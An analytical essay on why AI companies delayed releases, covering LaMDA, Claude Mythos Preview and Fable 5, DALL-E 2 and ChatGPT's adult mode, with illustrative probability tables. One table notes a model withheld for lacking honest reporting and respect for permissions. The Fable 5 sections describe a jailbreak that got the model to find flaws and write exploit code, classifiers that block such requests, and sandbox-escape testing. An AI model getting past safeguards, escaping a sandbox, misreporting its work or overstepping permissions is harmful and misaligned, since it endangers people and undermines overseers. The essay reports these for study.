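The project began around 2018 under the name Meena. Its developers, Daniel De Freitas and later Noam Shazeer, asked Google to give outside researchers access, build the chatbot into the Google Assistant, and offer a public demo. Executives turned them down, at least once because the program didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness, according to Fox Business's sources. The two left in late 2021 to found a chatbot company, Character. Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google later fired for publishing his conversations with LaMDA, said the company considered releasing a version in May 2022. He said it dropped the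 plan because his claims that LaMDA was sentient were causing controversy inside the company. That August, Google released three narrow public demos with filters, including a chat about dogs. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November.

Google had already measured how well LaMDA worked. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, scored it separately on three things:

- *Quality*: whether a reply made sense, fitted the conversation and was interesting.
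- *Safety*: whether a reply avoided harmful suggestions, unfair bias and the like. Paid raters judged this partly on conversations in which people had tried to provoke the model.
- *Groundedness*: of the replies that made claims about the world, the share that a known source supported.

LaMDA came close to the crowdworkers' level on several measures of quality and exceeded it on interestingness. It reached 73.2% on groundedness, so more than a quarter of its factual replies had no known source, even though it could look things up. In one conversation, an early draft of its reply claimed that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Joan Miró, although he had been making art for about half a century before her first solo exhibitions. The lookup step removed the claim. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that the models were "still far from the crowdworkers' performance" on both safety and groundedness.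 Making the model bigger did little for safety without extra training.

So in early 2022 there was good evidence for two of the possible reasons, wrong answers and unsafe ones. Executives added a third, reputational risk, at a staff meeting in December, where employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022) reports that Jeff Dean, the head of AI, said such systems "can make stuff up". The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reports that Dean and chief executive Sundar Pichai also said Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk". Both articles rely on CNBC's report of the meeting, so they count as one piece of evidence. In February, Hennessy said Google had hesitated because it didn't think the technology was "really ready for a product yet".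 Coleman's *Google didn't believe Bard AI was 'really ready' for a product yet* quotes him on both wrong and toxic answers.

| Reason | In an executive's words | What would remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual errors | It "can make stuff up" (Dean) | More accurate answers |
| Safety | It "sometimes says toxic things" (Hennessy) | Better training and filters |
| Reputational risk | Google must move "conservatively" (Pichai and Dean) | Fewer bad answers, or a public that expects them |

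The three overlap. A wrong answer about scuba diving can kill someone, while one about elephants is only embarrassing. Reputational risk also depends on the other two, because a chatbot that never said anything false or offensive would have done Google's reputation little harm. Worrying about reputation can also be legitimate, because people trust Google's answers and so may be more likely to act on a bad one.

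Some reports of the meeting seem to contradict Hennessy. TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times* paraphrases Pichai and Dean as saying that Google had the capability but needed to protect its reputation. The two executives and Hennessy probably meant different things by capability. Google could certainly build a chatbot but couldn't make it reliably accurate.

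#### What had changed by the time of Bard

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) quoted a Google spokesperson on 27 January saying the company had to consider "broader societal impacts" and was still testing its AI internally. Ten days later Google announced Bard, which ran on LaMDA, and on 21 March it opened Bard to some members of the public.

One change was the cost of running the model. Pichai (2023) wrote in *An important next step on our AI journey* that the first Bard used a much smaller LaMDA, which needed "significantly less computing power" and could therefore serve more users. If a full-sized chatbot cost ten times as much as a search, this was a real obstacle for a company with Google's traffic. But Thoppilan and colleagues had already trained two much smaller LaMDAs by January 2022, so a cheaper version was not a new idea.

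Google also said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years. It limited the launch and added guardrails and disclaimers. Some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

There is plenty of evidence that the old problems remained. One employee who tested Bard before launch called it "a pathological liar", and another wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly cause a crash, according to Insurance Journal. An internal note asking Google not to launch drew nearly 7,000 views. Bard got a fact wrong in its own February demonstration, which contributed to a fall of about $100 billion in Alphabet's market value. At the public opening in March, Pichai warned that "things will go wrong" (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*). In July, Google's UK head, Debbie Weinstein, discouraged people from using Bard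 to find specific facts and advised them to check its answers with a search engine (Fortune, 2023).

Google's standard for release had changed more clearly than the product. Employees told Bloomberg that by December senior managers had declared a "code red" and become more willing to take risks. The employees said managers had also decided that the public might forgive flaws in products called "experiments". Gennai told her team that child safety still had to score 100%, but that 80 or 85 might be enough for fairness, where the team would otherwise have aimed for 99. Google said at the time that it wanted to get Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement.

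ChatGPT showed that millions of people would use a chatbot that made mistakes, which reduced the reputational risk of releasing one. It also gave Google more to lose by waiting, but it didn't make LaMDA more accurate or less toxic.

The updating rule gives a rough idea of how much weight to give Google's launch, which came within four months of ChatGPT and over its own reviewers' objections. Each cell starts at 25%, with reputational risk under "neither". This example assumes the launch had a 10% chance if safety alone had been binding, 20% for practical limits alone, 5% for both and 60% for neither. The updated probabilities are about 11%, 21%, 5% and 63%. A more charitable reader, who thinks the new guardrails might have satisfied a company that cared only about safety, could raise the 10% to 30%. "Neither" would then still lead, but by less, at 52% to 26% for "safety alone".

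The calculation is flawed because it treats a reason as either strong enough to stop any launch or too weak to stop one. Google's safety concern may have been strong enough to stop a launch that promised little, but too weak to stop one on which its search business seemed to depend. On that reading, the concern was real in 2022, but the restriction was not a principled one, because Google dropped it in 2023 when keeping it would have put that business at risk.

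Pichai gave a different account in October 2025. According to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, he said Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" anyway, and that when ChatGPT came out, Google's chatbot still had many issues and wasn't at a level people would have accepted from Google. If that is right, ChatGPT barely changed the date, since Bard opened about four months after ChatGPT did. But Pichai was looking back on a race that Google had been criticised for losing, and the reports of a "code red" from early 2023 don't suggest that Google was on schedule.

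Google could still settle much of this by publishing safety and groundedness scores for the LaMDA of mid-2022 and the Bard of March 2023, measured on the same tests. A large improvement would support the view that Google had been waiting for a better product. If the scores were about the same, the launch would be hard to explain without reference to ChatGPT.

### Reasons that are sincere and convenient

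Whether a reason was true is separate from whether the people who gave it believed it. A company can cite a real danger it doesn't care about, or sincerely fear one that doesn't exist.

Google's own measurements showed that LaMDA had real faults. There is also fairly good evidence that Google's caution was sincere. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025) that the company had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He was admitting a mistake, and people seldom invent those. He also said Google had underinvested in computing power, so fear wasn't the only thing that slowed it down. Sloan, an outsider who had tried a Google writing model, told Fortune in February 2023, "I believe them — that they're being thoughtful and cautious". Sloan's experience also hints at a capability limit, since the model wrote dull sentences full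 of clichés.

Google's caution also suited its business. According to current and former employees, executives worried that a public demo might hurt search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's revenue. A manager in that position has two reasons to be cautious and may not know which one is driving the decision.

Thompson's essay makes this kind of argument about Anthropic. Thompson reasons that an AI lab that only sells access to its models may never recover its costs, because rivals soon copy a strong model. The lab does better if people work directly in its own products, which keeps them as customers and supplies data for training the next model. Thompson then points out that the steps Anthropic justifies on safety grounds often serve these commercial interests too. When the company released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, it began keeping all customers'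 data for 30 days, even though it had promised some businesses that it would keep none. Anthropic said it needed the data to catch people who bypass the safeguards, and that it would not train on it.

Anthropic also limited how much Fable would help people build frontier language models, because it was concerned that other developers might advance without adequate safeguards. At first, users couldn't see when the limit applied. Anthropic later changed this, and an older model now openly handles such requests. Both versions of the limit hinder competitors.

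Thompson has some sympathy with the cynical view that these reasons are excuses, but thinks they persuade people because "to Anthropic, they aren't justifications". In this account, the company really believes it is unusually aware of the dangers, and employees who share that belief are keen to work there. Thompson's closest comparison is Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users, "and often they were". For example, a phone maker that blocks outside software may earn more and also protect people from viruses.

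The Apple comparison is useful because it allows for a reason that is profitable, sincere and correct at once. But Thompson lists policies that suited Anthropic, and a similar list could be made for almost any company. A fair test would be to list all of Anthropic's safety decisions, including the ones that lost it money, and check whether the convenient ones are unusually common.

Thompson makes two predictions that can be checked against what Anthropic does. The first is that Anthropic will increasingly restrict its API, the interface through which other companies build on its models, and will give safety as the reason. The second is that it will eventually train on the data it now retains, unless the new policy drives away many customers. Thompson's account would be weaker if Anthropic kept offering its strongest models through the API, if an outside body held the data so that Anthropic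 couldn't train on it, or if Anthropic adopted costly safety measures with no commercial benefit. Thompson's view that Anthropic is sincere needs a separate test. The cynics would be right about that if internal messages showed managers choosing a policy for commercial reasons and looking for a safety argument afterwards.

The social theorist Jon Elster described another way people can come to believe a convenient reason. His book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster is mainly interested in people who stop wanting what they cannot have. They don't notice the change, so it differs from both lying and a deliberate effort to be content. A team that has failed for a year to build a reliable agent could come to feel, sincerely, that users are better off without one.

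Thompson's account concerns reasons that benefit the company, whereas Elster's concerns things it can't get, so they predict different behaviour once the feature works. Elster noted that sour-grapes preferences tend to reverse when the option becomes available, while preferences that come from experience tend to last. If sour grapes explains a safety objection, the objection should appear after the engineers have run into trouble and fade when the feature starts working, even if no new safeguard has been added. Thompson would expect the objection to last as long as it suits the business.

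A dated memo that raised the danger before anyone had tried to build the feature would be strong evidence that the safety concern didn't arise from the developer's inability to build it. So would keeping the restriction for a year or two after the feature became possible. If the developer lifted the restriction because a new filter passed its tests, that would suggest it was responding to new evidence about the risk.

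Sour grapes is a poor explanation for why Google held LaMDA back. Google had a working chatbot and employees who were asking to release it, and its executives objected on grounds of safety and fairness as early as 2020. It seems more likely that the executives were sincerely cautious and that their caution also protected the search business, which would explain why it weakened when ChatGPT threatened that business. Confirming this would require seeing what the executives wrote to each other before November 2022.

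## Worked example of Claude Mythos Preview, April to June 2026

Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview is better documented than Google's decision to hold back LaMDA, where much of the evidence about Google's reasons comes from what employees said afterwards. Anthropic announced its decision on 7 April 2026 and released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. A draft of the announcement had leaked in March, so outsiders can compare the reasons in the draft with the ones Anthropic published.

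Safety was probably a binding limit. It is much less clear whether Anthropic could have served the model to everyone in April if the safeguards had been ready.

### From the leak to the public release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, according to the company's *System Card* (2026), a document of more than 200 pages on the model's abilities and risks. The company had first spent 24 hours checking whether the model was likely to damage its internal systems.

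The public learned about the model on 26 March, when Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could find them. In one of them, a draft blog post announcing Claude Mythos, Anthropic warned of serious cybersecurity risks and noted that the model was expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was being deliberate about the release because the model was so capable, and did not mention cost in the published statement.

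On 7 April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations received access.

Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It hoped to eventually offer models of the same class to all its users, but said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them out on an upcoming version of Claude Opus, a less risky model.

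Fable 5 came out 63 days later. Separate AI systems called *classifiers* look for dangerous requests and stop it from answering them. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. The day Fable 5 came out, Anthropic also gave its Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

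Anthropic called Mythos 5 an upgrade to Mythos Preview, so Fable 5 was not Mythos Preview with filters. The model Anthropic withheld in April therefore never went on general sale. The newer model was also much cheaper, which makes it harder to tell why Anthropic changed its mind.

### How the stated reason changed

| Date | Who gave the reason | Why access was limited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 26 March | Anthropic, in the unpublished draft | Cybersecurity risk and the cost of serving the model |
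| 26 March | A spokesperson | The strength of the model's capabilities |
| 7 April | Anthropic, in the announcement and system card | Mainly the model's cyber capabilities |
| 9 June | Anthropic, in the launch post for Fable 5 | Misuse risk for some requests, and limited capacity for subscribers |
| October | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Safeguards that were unfinished until June |

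The draft gave a mix of reasons, while the April announcement cited only safety. Anthropic may have cut the less flattering reason before publishing, but its plan had also changed. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the draft that it would start with a small group and gradually expand access through its API. By April, it no longer planned a general release of this model.

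Cost is a poor explanation for that change, because Anthropic's staff had been running the model since February and presumably knew what it cost. The newer information was about security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a month of testing in which Anthropic's researchers found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. If the draft predates these findings, they could explain why Anthropic became more cautious. But the draft's date isn't public, and Anthropic called the leaked files early drafts, so the order of events is a guess.

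In the system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision was "largely" due to the cyber capabilities, which allows for other reasons without naming any.

Amodei gave his account in October, while defending the company against critics. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that he said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！* (2026), adds that he counted from February, when Anthropic had trained its first model of this class. The four months therefore include about six weeks between the first internal use and the April announcement. Ordinary testing for any new model would have taken some of that time, so safety probably accounted for less than four months of the delay.

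### Evidence that safety was a binding limit

Mythos Preview was clearly good enough to offer to customers, so a capability limit was not holding it back. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that it made them roughly four times as productive as they would be without any AI. (Anthropic warned that its research as a whole was not going four times as fast.)

There was also experimental evidence of the danger. Carlini and colleagues tested whether models could write exploits, working code that takes advantage of a software flaw, for known flaws in the Firefox browser. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

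This test was easier than attacking a real, up-to-date browser. Anthropic acknowledged that it had left out some of Firefox's defences, including the process sandbox, which limits what malicious code can reach. Almost every successful run also relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had already fixed. Mythos Preview still beat the older models after Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test. The result is good evidence of a large jump in skill, but weaker evidence about how much damage the model could have done.

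Mozilla's experience supports the claim of a jump in capability. It had used Opus 4.6 to find and fix 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. With Mythos it found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*. The browser versions differed, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but that is unlikely to explain most of a twelvefold difference.

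Outside testers who had the model before the announcement reported more mixed results. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, a task they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. But it failed in a simulated industrial control environment and did not find a new way out of a properly configured, fully updated sandbox. The simulated networks lacked active defenders. The testers concluded that the model could attack at least small companies with weak security, which is serious enough to make a general release risky.

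No internal rule required Anthropic to withhold the model. In a footnote to the system card, the company said its decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. A sceptic could reasonably worry about this, because a company that restricts a model at its own discretion can lift the restriction the same way. The lack of a requirement also means that Anthropic's managers chose to restrict the model when their own policy would have let them sell it.

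#### The safeguards Anthropic announced and then built

Anthropic seems to have followed its plan, announced in April, to try out blocking cyber requests on an Opus model first. In June it compared Fable 5's safeguards with those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and noted that Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked such requests.

A company that was waiting for chips could have published the same plan, but it would have risked having to delay the product or break its word if the safeguards didn't work. Anthropic never published a test that the safeguards had to pass before release. Its wording changed from "progress" in April to "robust enough for a general release" in June, and Anthropic made that judgment itself.

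The safeguards made the product worse, mainly for particular users. Anthropic's early data showed that they affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but for the time being Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so biologists who chose the new model would often get answers from the older one. Dianne Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product, told Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that the safeguards would also affect some legitimate security and scientific work.

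It seems unlikely that sessions were diverted to Opus 4.8 to save computing power. Opus 4.8 probably uses less computing power, but a company trying to save it would do better to limit everyone's use than to divert one session in twenty and annoy its scientific customers.

Anthropic also moved staff from other teams in the month before the launch, doubling the number of people working on the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). One would expect this if the safeguards were the last obstacle, and roughly the same if the cheaper model was ready, managers had picked a date, and the safeguards had to catch up. In both cases Anthropic was unwilling to launch without safeguards, which is the main requirement for a safety explanation. But the safeguards were the reason the release took until June only in the first case.

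### Evidence of a serving limit

The best evidence that Anthropic lacked the capacity for a general release is its own leaked draft. The Decoder quotes it as calling the model "very expensive for us to serve", and Anthropic wrote that it was working to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". The second statement makes efficiency a condition for releasing the model widely, in a document Anthropic had not yet decided to publish.

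Anthropic was also struggling to keep up with demand for its existing products. The Information reported that the company's annualised sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of 2026, and that its services had become less reliable because server capacity wasn't keeping pace. Releasing a large new model to everyone would probably have made those services even less reliable.

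Prices fit the same explanation. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. After their free credits ran out, Glasswing partners were to pay $25 per million tokens they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it wrote. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost $10 and $50, or 60% less. Axios notes that these lower prices were still double those of Anthropic's Opus models, so Mythos Preview had cost about five times as much as Opus.

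The price cut is what one would expect if Anthropic had made the model more efficient before releasing it, as the draft had promised. But *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on the launch, points out that Anthropic disclosed neither the size nor the architecture of the new models. Outsiders can't tell whether the lower price reflects a smaller model, better software or a thinner profit margin.

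Two further reports support the theory but deserve less weight. The Financial Times, relying on unnamed sources, also linked the limited release to computing power. OpenAI made a similar case about Anthropic's shortage in a memo to investors, but it was competing with Anthropic for their money and gained from making its rival look short of chips.

#### Replies to the compute theory

Amodei replied that Mythos used a tiny fraction of Anthropic's compute, and other employees also denied that a shortage explained the decision. If he meant the model's use at the time, this is easy to believe, because about fifty organisations had access and they would use little compute compared with millions of customers. But it doesn't show whether Anthropic had enough compute for a general release. An estimate of what that release would have needed would be much more informative.

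The same problem applies to the free use Anthropic gave its partners. It promised up to $100 million in credits, which is about two days of sales at an annual rate of $19 billion, so the offer is less generous than it sounds for a company with no chips to spare.

Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher who disputed the company's account of GPT-2, also doubted the compute theory. His opinion is better evidence than the staff denials because he was not defending his own employer.

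A better argument against the theory is that a serving limit rarely has to stop a launch. A company that is short of chips can charge more, cap each customer's use or keep a waiting list. In June, for example, Anthropic sold Fable 5 to anyone who paid by use but included it in subscriptions only until 22 June, unless capacity allowed an extension. In April it could have put Mythos Preview on sale at $125 per million tokens and relied on the price to limit demand.

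That might have annoyed subscribers who couldn't afford the new model, and big corporate customers could still have used it enough to slow down everything else. Even so, a chip shortage explains a small or expensive release better than it explains no public release.

### Theories about copying and publicity

Some people suspected that Anthropic was protecting the model from *distillation*, in which a competitor trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. This would fit Thompson's argument that Anthropic's safety measures often suit its business.

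Anthropic did care about distillation. In June it built a classifier to detect distillation and explained that distilled copies made in authoritarian countries could circulate without safeguards.

Distillation was probably not the main reason for the April decision. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Google and Microsoft, which build their own AI models. Anthropic's terms limited them to cybersecurity work, and it may trust them more than unknown customers abroad, but it would probably have chosen different partners if distillation had been its main concern. Anthropic also released Fable 5 worldwide, with only a classifier to hinder copying.

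Publicity is another possible motive, since GPT-2 had shown that people pay attention to a model its developer won't release. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, was among the critics of the Mythos release. *Behold Mythos!* reported suspicions that the warnings were marketing, though it concluded that splitting the release in two was reasonable. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, was persuaded on the day of the announcement and titled his piece *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

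The attention is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, because the announcement would have made headlines whether or not the danger was real. Evidence about the model's abilities is more useful. The marketing theory would look much stronger if Mozilla had found 25 bugs instead of 271.

### Putting numbers on the four explanations

The four cells from the previous section can show how this evidence combines. The model worked, so the only practical limit left is a limit on serving it. The "neither" cell covers motives such as distillation and publicity. Each cell starts with a probability of 25%.

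The calculation uses two pieces of evidence, and all the probabilities are illustrative:

- The leaked draft, in which Anthropic said the model needed to be more efficient before a general release. This gets a probability of 0.8 if a serving limit was binding and 0.2 if it wasn't.
- The costly safeguards on Fable 5. These get 0.8 if safety was binding and 0.3 if it wasn't.

The result for each cell is the product of its two numbers, rescaled. The equal starting values cancel out. The last column changes only one input, from 0.3 to 0.7.

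| Cell | Draft | Safeguards | Product | Result | Result with 0.7 in place of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 58% | 43% |
| Serving limit alone | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 22% | 37% |
| Safety alone | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 15% | 11% |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 5% | 9% |

With the original numbers, the most likely explanation is "both", meaning that either safety or a serving limit alone would have been enough to cause the restriction. Adding up the cells gives a 73% chance that safety was binding and an 80% chance that a serving limit was.

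The changed column shows how fragile this result is. A sceptic could argue that Anthropic had to build strict safeguards whatever its real reason was, because it had said publicly in April that the model was too risky to release without them and would have looked dishonest releasing one without them in June. On that view, the safeguards are only slightly more likely if safety was binding than if it wasn't. The chance that safety was binding then falls from 73% to 53%, and "serving limit alone" becomes almost as likely as "both".

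Someone who trusts Anthropic more could dispute the other input, the 0.2 for the draft. Companies often warn customers that a large model will be expensive, so the draft might be fairly likely even if cost would never have stopped the release. Raising the 0.2 would make "safety alone" more probable.

The method also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know which cell is true. That is doubtful because the same company wrote the draft and built the safeguards, and the same managers may have approved both.

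### Why the June release left the question open

Outsiders learn most when one limit disappears before the other. Here, as far as the public could see, both limits went away at about the same time. On 9 June Anthropic announced safeguards that it considered good enough and a model that cost less than half as much to use. It had also signed deals for more computing power that spring. These events fit both the safety explanation, because of the new classifiers, and the compute explanation, because of the lower price.

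The dates of the compute deals don't help much, since a contract can be signed before the data centre is working. Internal records showing whether the cheaper model or the classifiers were ready first would be more useful.

Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 gives a partial answer. They are the same underlying model at the same price, so they should cost about the same to serve. But Anthropic released the version with full safeguards to everyone and limited the other to selected partners. A shortage of chips can't easily explain that difference. In October Anthropic expanded a programme that gives security professionals access with fewer blocks, but they still have to apply and qualify. Anthropic therefore restricted the less protected version for at least four months for reasons other than its cost.

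This is better evidence for the safety explanation than anything available in April, and it makes "serving limit alone" considerably less likely. It doesn't rule that out, because Anthropic was consulting the US government about who could have Mythos 5, and dropping the restriction would have undermined its public explanation for the April decision.

We can't tell from this comparison whether Anthropic limited the release for safety alone or for both safety and capacity, because nobody saw what it would have done in April with good safeguards and an expensive model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 while it was still rationing subscribers, so some shortage of capacity was tolerable. But Mythos Preview cost customers two and a half times as much per token as Fable 5, and a general release might have strained capacity too far. To settle this, Anthropic would need to publish its April estimate of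 demand for a general release and its capacity at the time.

### The government directive of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

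The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners. The researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic complied but objected publicly the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying this standard across the industry would essentially stop new releases.

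Anthropic then tested what capabilities the jailbreak had exposed. It found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could also produce the one piece of exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. If these tests are right, the Amazon researchers had bypassed a safeguard without reaching the abilities that made Mythos worth restricting.

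Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that anyone who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and said that Fable 5's was much larger than for any earlier launch. According to the company, the jailbreak got into this margin but not past it.

#### How the suspension ended

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

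By then Anthropic had trained another classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic agreed to give the government earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards. It also started work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The proposed scale is based on how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

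The new classifier is weaker evidence of Anthropic's commitment to safety than the original ones. The company was losing sales every day the model was offline, so it had a strong commercial reason to accept more false alarms. Bove also mentions a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted the administration's requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The company wanted to keep the model on sale and disagreed with the government about how much risk was acceptable.

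The episode is some evidence that the safeguards were working, though they were far from perfect. Before the launch, outside researchers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, without discovering a *universal jailbreak*, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test period. At launch, Anthropic warned that it probably couldn't prevent every universal jailbreak, and said it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch the people using them. The discovery of a narrow jailbreak in the first week is consistent with that warning and aim.

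Most of this reassurance comes from Anthropic, which badly needed the controls lifted. Anthropic ran the comparison with weaker models and reported that government researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government's decision to lift the controls is more independent support, since officials could have kept them. But the government was also negotiating future cooperation with Anthropic, so the test results may not have been the only reason for its decision.

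The suspension needs its own entry in the record, under outside causes. Otherwise a reader might count the June gap as another case of Anthropic withholding a model for safety, when Anthropic had opposed the suspension.

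## When the missing part is the safeguard itself

Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from the public until it had classifiers that could block dangerous requests. The models worked, but the classifiers needed to make them acceptable to sell were not ready. Such cases are the hardest to label because the company held the product back for safety and also had not finished building it.

A hotel with a finished swimming pool but no lifeguard is in the same position. If it keeps the pool closed, it does so for safety. But it also plans to open the pool as soon as a lifeguard starts, and a family booking for August would want to know that.

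### Two views of the wait

On one view, the hotel has made a real safety choice. Nothing physically stops guests from swimming, and a less careful owner would let them in at their own risk. A safeguard counts as missing only because someone has decided to require it. A company that didn't care about deepfakes would consider its image generator finished without a deepfake filter. The developer also loses sales by waiting, which makes the delay a costly signal.

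On the other view, this is an engineering delay. The product will ship once the safeguard is built, just as it would if it were waiting for a payment page or a Spanish translation. Calling the delay a principle misleads people about how long it will last. The developer decides how many engineers work on the safeguard and how good it has to be, so it can shorten the wait whenever the product becomes more valuable.

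The two sides differ over what the word "safety" leads a listener to expect, though they could agree on every fact about a case. A more exact statement would remove most of the dispute. If a developer said, "We won't offer this until our age check misses fewer than one minor in a hundred," the public would learn that the developer takes the risk seriously and that the restriction is temporary. Such a statement is a *release condition*, a test that the developer announces in advance and must meet before it lifts the restriction.

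### Whether anyone shipped without the safeguard

Developers rarely commit to a number, so the next best evidence is whether a comparable product went on sale without the safeguard and, if so, who sold it.

When a developer says it delayed a product because a safeguard was missing, it helps to check whether anyone sold a similar product without that safeguard in the meantime. If a rival did, the developer could probably have done the same and gave up customers by waiting, which supports the view that the delay was a safety choice. If the developer itself did, the missing safeguard evidently wasn't enough to stop it, so something else may explain the delay. If nobody did, we learn little, since the product may not have been ready anywhere.

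The test depends heavily on the word "comparable". A developer's own earlier product, for example, may date from before anyone understood the risk.

| Product | Restriction | Missing tool | What arrived | What the developer then allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DALL-E 2, 2022 | No uploads of realistic faces | A way to catch deceptive edits | New detection techniques | Uploading and editing faces |
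| ChatGPT's adult mode, 2025–26 | No erotica | A reliable age check | Age prediction, with many errors | Nothing: OpenAI shelved the feature |
| Claude for Chrome, 2025–26 | 1,000 users | Defences against hidden instructions | Better classifiers and more resistant models | Use on all paid plans |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | No release | Honest reporting and respect for permissions | A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra | Release of the successor only |

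### DALL-E 2 and photos of faces

OpenAI began a limited preview of DALL-E 2, its image generator, in April 2022. Users could upload photos for the system to alter, but it rejected any with realistic faces. OpenAI said the aim was "minimizing the risk of DALL·E being misused to create deceptive content". It also blocked attempts to depict public figures. OpenAI listed these measures among the steps it had taken "during the research preview", which suggests they might end when the preview did.

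The ban on faces ended on 19 September. Nono.MA's *Editing photos with faces on DALL·E is back* (2022) reproduces OpenAI's message to users, which credited "improvements in our safety system". Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (2022) reports that OpenAI had built new "detection and response techniques" to stop misuse. The wording suggests that OpenAI had moved from refusing every face to looking for harmful edits, which is harder and could easily have taken some months.

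The same message emphasized what customers wanted. People missed trying out hairstyles on themselves and editing the backgrounds of family photos, and a reconstructive surgeon had been using DALL-E to help patients picture their results. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) reported both the better safety system and the demand from users. Demand gives a company a reason to settle for a filter that is only fairly good, though it doesn't make the filter itself worse. The word "improvements" doesn't show how good this one was.

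By then OpenAI also had a rival with looser rules. In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people could run on their own computers, where no company could refuse an upload. OpenAI kept its ban for about another month. Keeping it despite a looser rival fits a safety choice, though competition may also have hastened its end. The engineering-delay view better predicts how long the ban would last, since OpenAI lifted it within six months and so it was not a settled position on faces.

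### ChatGPT's adult mode

ChatGPT's limits on erotica had little to do with ability, since a model that can write a love story can write an explicit one. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026), Sam Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI would "treat adult users like adults" as it rolled out its age-gating tools more fully. The tools would let OpenAI relax some restrictions and allow erotica for verified adults. Altman's principle was therefore a reason to lift the restriction, and the obstacle was the age check.

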